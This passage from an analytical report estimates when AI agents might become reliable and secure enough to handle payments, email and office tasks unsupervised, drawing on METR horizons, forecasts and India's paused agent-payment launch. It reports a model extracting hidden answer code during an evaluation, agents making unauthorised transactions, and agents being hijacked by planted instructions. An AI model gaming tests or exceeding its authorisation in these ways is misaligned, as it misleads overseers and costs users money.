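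Small losses can still add up. If agents made 1% of August's payments and got one in a thousand wrong, they would make about 245,000 wrong payments that month. Someone would have to handle the complaints, even if most were about a few rupees.

NPCI had planned to launch the protocol on 10 September, but the evening before, it told the industry that the launch was on hold. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) cites five people who say NPCI is waiting for clearance from the central bank. NPCI was to spend the following months working on user protection, liability when agents go wrong, and governance. In late October, an executive at the payments company Juspay expected standards for payments made by agents to emerge within 12 to 18 months.

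A registry can keep out unknown agents and help investigators trace a payment, but an approved agent can still make mistakes or follow a planted instruction. The policy analyst Era Sakhuja, in *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent*, adds that a registry identifies which agent acted but doesn't settle who is responsible. She wants each user's permission to specify a purpose, an amount, a period and the permitted merchants, and she wants users to be able to revoke permissions from one place. She also wants a record of how the agent understood the request, because a log of only the amount and merchant can't resolve a dispute about whether the agent should have bought the item.

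The delay is some evidence that agents must be trusted before they are widely used. India had a payment network, interested companies and simple first uses, but questions of trust and liability still delayed the launch.

### Three tasks compared

The required evidence differs greatly between tasks. The thresholds in the table below are illustrative and don't come from any standard. They use the earlier break-even rule, on the assumption that a check catches every error before it takes effect:

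- For sorting files, a check costs $1 and a misplaced file costs $20, so the tolerable failure rate is 5%.
- For answering email, a check costs $1 and a bad reply costs $100, which gives 1%.
- For paying invoices, a check costs $5 and a wrong payment costs $5,000, which gives 0.1%.

The last column uses results from earlier sections, none of which tested exactly these tasks.

| Task | Tolerable failure rate | Reliability test | Security test | Does published evidence meet them? |
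|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting files | 5% | 59 clean runs on copies of the company's own folders | A tester issuing the agent's commands can't send files out or touch the backups | Reliability: no. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of short desktop tasks in June 2026. Security: depends on the set-up, and a company can test its own. |
| Answering email | 1% | 299 clean runs on real messages, with leaks and false promises counted separately | Independent attackers with a stated budget can't extract other messages, and losses stay low in a pilot | No. Agents broke a safety requirement in 15.7% of ShellBench attempts, and known attacks still worked in about 2% of scenarios against the best-protected models. |
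| Paying invoices | 0.1% | 2,995 clean runs, including duplicates, foreign currencies and changed bank details | The agent can pay only approved suppliers, up to a cap; independent attacks fail; losses stay low in a pilot with real money | No. GPT-6 Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3% even with an approval policy, in tests with deliberately ambiguous instructions. |

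## When might agents meet both conditions?

No one can predict with much confidence when agents will be ready. If current trends continue, agents could become reliable enough for short office tasks between now and the early 2030s. The range is wide because the best trend data come from software tasks, and because small differences in method change the estimates a lot at high success rates. There is no comparable trend to extend for security.

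### How earlier forecasts turned out

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might progress. It predicted that by mid-2025 companies would advertise computer-use agents as personal assistants, which would ask users to confirm purchases and "struggle to get widespread usage". It also forecast that the best agents would score 65% on OSWorld, up from Operator's 38%.

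*Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) reports that the best score by mid-July was only 45.2%. One of the scenario's authors replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 62% on 29 September. On 3 October an agent based on GPT-5 reached 70% by making ten attempts at each task and choosing the best.

Those later scores come from OSWorld-Verified, while the forecast was about the original test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher on the new edition (36%, up from 28%) but Operator scored lower (31%, down from 38%), so it isn't clear whether the new edition was easier. One critic estimated that the best agents would have scored only about 56% on the original. Depending on which edition counts, agents either reached the forecast score about a month late or clearly missed it.

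The prediction about usage did better. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judges it correct, though it gives little evidence. It also estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In October 2025, agents' best score on a benchmark of short desktop tasks roughly matched the human score, but agents still weren't in widespread use, so the benchmark was a poor guide to adoption.

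In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts about tasks that are closer to unsupervised work. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for around 20 guests by the end of the year. The agent would have to find a date, send invitations, track replies, and order food and decorations within a budget. She gave it about a 20% chance of being able to organise a typical wedding for 100 guests by then, which also requires finding a venue and negotiating with caterers and photographers.

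Both forecasts run until the end of December, and she scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). She called the child's party unclear. She leaned towards thinking that no agent had done it yet, but an agent might manage if someone put more work and money into the set-up than such a party justifies. She judged the wedding to be clearly far off, and expected unreliability and poor judgement to cause serious trouble in a project of that size.

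Her forecast for software was much too cautious. In January she expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. METR estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and she raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence. By August she thought progress in logistics roughly matched her predictions and progress in mathematics was well ahead of them. Fast progress in software therefore doesn't imply equally fast progress in logistics.

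### Extending METR's trend

In May 2026 the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was 3 hours 6 minutes, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, it reaches a length h after

d × log₂(h / h₀) months.

If the 80% horizon doubles every four months, it would reach eight hours in late October 2026 and 40 hours around August 2027. If it doubles every seven months, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025, it would reach those lengths in February 2027 and mid-2028. Naam gives the May figure as four hours, which would bring the dates for four-month doubling forward by about six weeks.

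METR's November update suggests that the faster pace has continued. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. He doesn't give the success rate, but it is probably 50%, METR's usual headline figure. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, so its 80% horizon was at most about a fifth as long. At that ratio, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply an 80% horizon of at most about eight hours, roughly what the extrapolation gives for autumn.

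That is much slower than *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project, keeping up with the scenario would take an 80% coding horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. The four-month trend gives about 12 hours, a tenth of that.

The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expects a success rate of 50% to 80% on eight-hour tasks by 2030. By February 2026, agents had already passed the lower end of that range on METR's software tasks. The forecast looks too slow for well-specified software work, but it could be about right for messier work.

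The horizons have also become harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of the tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model exploited a bug or used a forbidden method. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If METR counted such runs as successes, untrustworthy behavior would make the agent appear more reliable.

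### From software to office work

A horizon measured on software is little help in predicting how agents will handle expense claims unless the difference between the two fields is known. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In its July 2025 comparison, which included OSWorld, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both horizons double every four months, visual computer use is 21 to 27 months behind software.

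The gap between computer-use and software horizons was probably still large in mid-2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished less than a quarter of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows that take a person under 45 minutes, so their 50% horizon on such work was probably well below 45 minutes. The older Opus 4.6 had a horizon at least 16 times as long on software tasks. Some of the difference arises because XLANG Lab deliberately chose difficult workflows for OSWorld 2.0.

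An 80% success rate is also far below many of the break-even points calculated earlier, such as 97.5% for an error that costs $200. The table shows when an agent would reach two higher success rates on a task that takes a person 12 minutes, if horizons double every four months from METR's May figure. It gives results for both the constant-hazard model and the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. The last column shows the results if horizons for computer use are still 40 times shorter than those for software.

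| Success rate | Curve | Software task | Computer-use task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | Constant hazard | Already reached | November 2027 |
| 97.5% | κ = 0.6 | October 2026 | July 2028 |
| 99.9% | Constant hazard | August 2027 | May 2029 |
| 99.9% | κ = 0.6 | May 2029 | February 2031 |

These dates illustrate how much the assumptions matter and are not forecasts. For a 99.9% success rate, the same May 2026 measurement is compatible with dates three and a half years apart.

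METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow much the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons, but even the 80% horizon has risen unevenly. It stalled between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then rose to three hours within about half a year.

Agents could also become ready for office work later than the table suggests, for reasons the curves don't account for. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole. The human times come from people with little background in the task. An experienced clerk would be faster, so a task at the limit of an agent's eight-hour horizon would take that clerk less than eight hours.

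Data from real work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that unaided success on two- to four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October, which means the odds of success nearly tripled, from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds kept growing at that rate, agents would reach a 97.5% success rate on these tasks around the end of 2028.

Two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, and success rates varied widely between types of task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A company could therefore let agents do some jobs unsupervised years before others.

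Naam is more pessimistic. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The 33-fold gap he found would amount to a delay of about 20 months if real-world horizons grew as fast as METR's, but if they grow more slowly, the gap will keep widening and adding a fixed delay to METR's dates won't account for it.

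### Does each "nine" take as long as the last?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software, argued for patience in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a demo that works 90% of the time has its first "nine" of reliability. Reaching 99% takes about as much work again, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

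His argument is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. With a constant hazard, an agent's failure rate on a short task is roughly proportional to the task's length divided by the agent's horizon, so the horizon must grow tenfold to cut failures tenfold. That takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the current pace. With κ at 0.6, the horizon must grow 46-fold, which takes 5.5 doublings, or about 22 months. In both models, each additional nine takes the same amount of time, and in the second that time is close to Tesla's.

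One reply is that each nine of reliability could take as much work as the last but less time. This will happen if AI companies do twice as much research each year, partly by using their own models. Karpathy's experience at Tesla doesn't rule this out.

Many office tasks don't need many nines of reliability, where each nine is a tenfold cut in failures. An agent that improves from 80% to 97.5% reliability cuts its failures eightfold, slightly less than one nine. Improving from 80% to 99.9% requires a 200-fold cut, or 2.3 nines.

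A company can also add a nine of reliability without a better model, by introducing a check that catches nine out of ten failures before they do harm. The rate of uncaught failures then immediately falls to a tenth of what it was. This works only if someone can build such a check for the task.

### Why security has no trend line

A software task that takes a person an hour is about as hard in 2027 as it was in 2025, so METR can plot old and new models on one chart. But attacks don't have a fixed difficulty. A hidden instruction that fooled most agents last year may fail this year because developers have trained their models on it, and an attacker may have found a new one that works.

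The tests also change. OpenAI has retired tests that became too easy for its models, and publishers report different results for the same model on Gray Swan's benchmark. A trend line through these results would reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

Even a reliable downward trend in attack success rates wouldn't show that users were becoming safer. The number of hijackings is the number of attacks multiplied by the share that succeed. If vendors halve that share and criminals double their attempts every six months, the number of hijackings stays the same. Better models help both sides, since developers and criminals could use the same model to find weaknesses.

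Dated forecasts of agent security seem to be rare. *AI 2027*'s description of mid-2025 agents doesn't include one, and neither do Cotra's ten qualitative forecasts for 2026. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, but its statement gives no date by which the risk might become tolerable.

Forecasters could instead ask when vendors will lift particular restrictions. Claude Duet, for example, currently needs the user's approval for every payment. If Anthropic dropped that rule for purchases under $100 and promised to refund losses caused by planted instructions, the change would be public and would show that a company with its own money at stake considered the risk acceptable.

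### Can better models check their own work?

People who expect rapid progress point to AI's growing role in AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

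In recursive self-improvement (RSI), each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away and that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If horizons began to double every two months, the latest date in the table above would move from February 2031 to autumn 2028.

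The evidence for this view has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Second, the estimated speed-up applies to tasks that are easy to measure, which excludes much office work.

Sceptics emphasise that second point. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and therefore works best where a program can recognise success, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that it is unclear how far those gains carry over to work that is harder to score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. Epoch AI gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

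The two sides differ mainly over whether better models can supply the missing checks. Suppose an agent gets 5% of expense claims wrong. A second model that catches 90% of those errors would leave 0.5% of claims wrong, and a third that is equally good and fully independent would reduce that to 0.05%. With checkers like these, reliability could improve very quickly. But if half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that both checkers share, at least 2.5% of claims will still be wrong however many such checkers the company adds.

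Evidence on how well AI models can judge work is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' desktop tests, the best AI judge agreed with human labels almost as often as an independent person did. When METR had models score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people. An expense claim is much closer to a desktop task than to philosophy, because a checker can compare the total with the receipts. So the fast view is more plausible for routine office work than for planning a wedding, where a result can meet every written requirement and still disappoint the couple.

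Checking helps less with security than with reliability, because an attacker can try to fool the checker as well as the agent. Rapid progress in AI might make agents reliable within a year or two without reducing attackers' advantage. In that case, how soon a company could leave an agent unsupervised would depend mostly on how much access the job requires.
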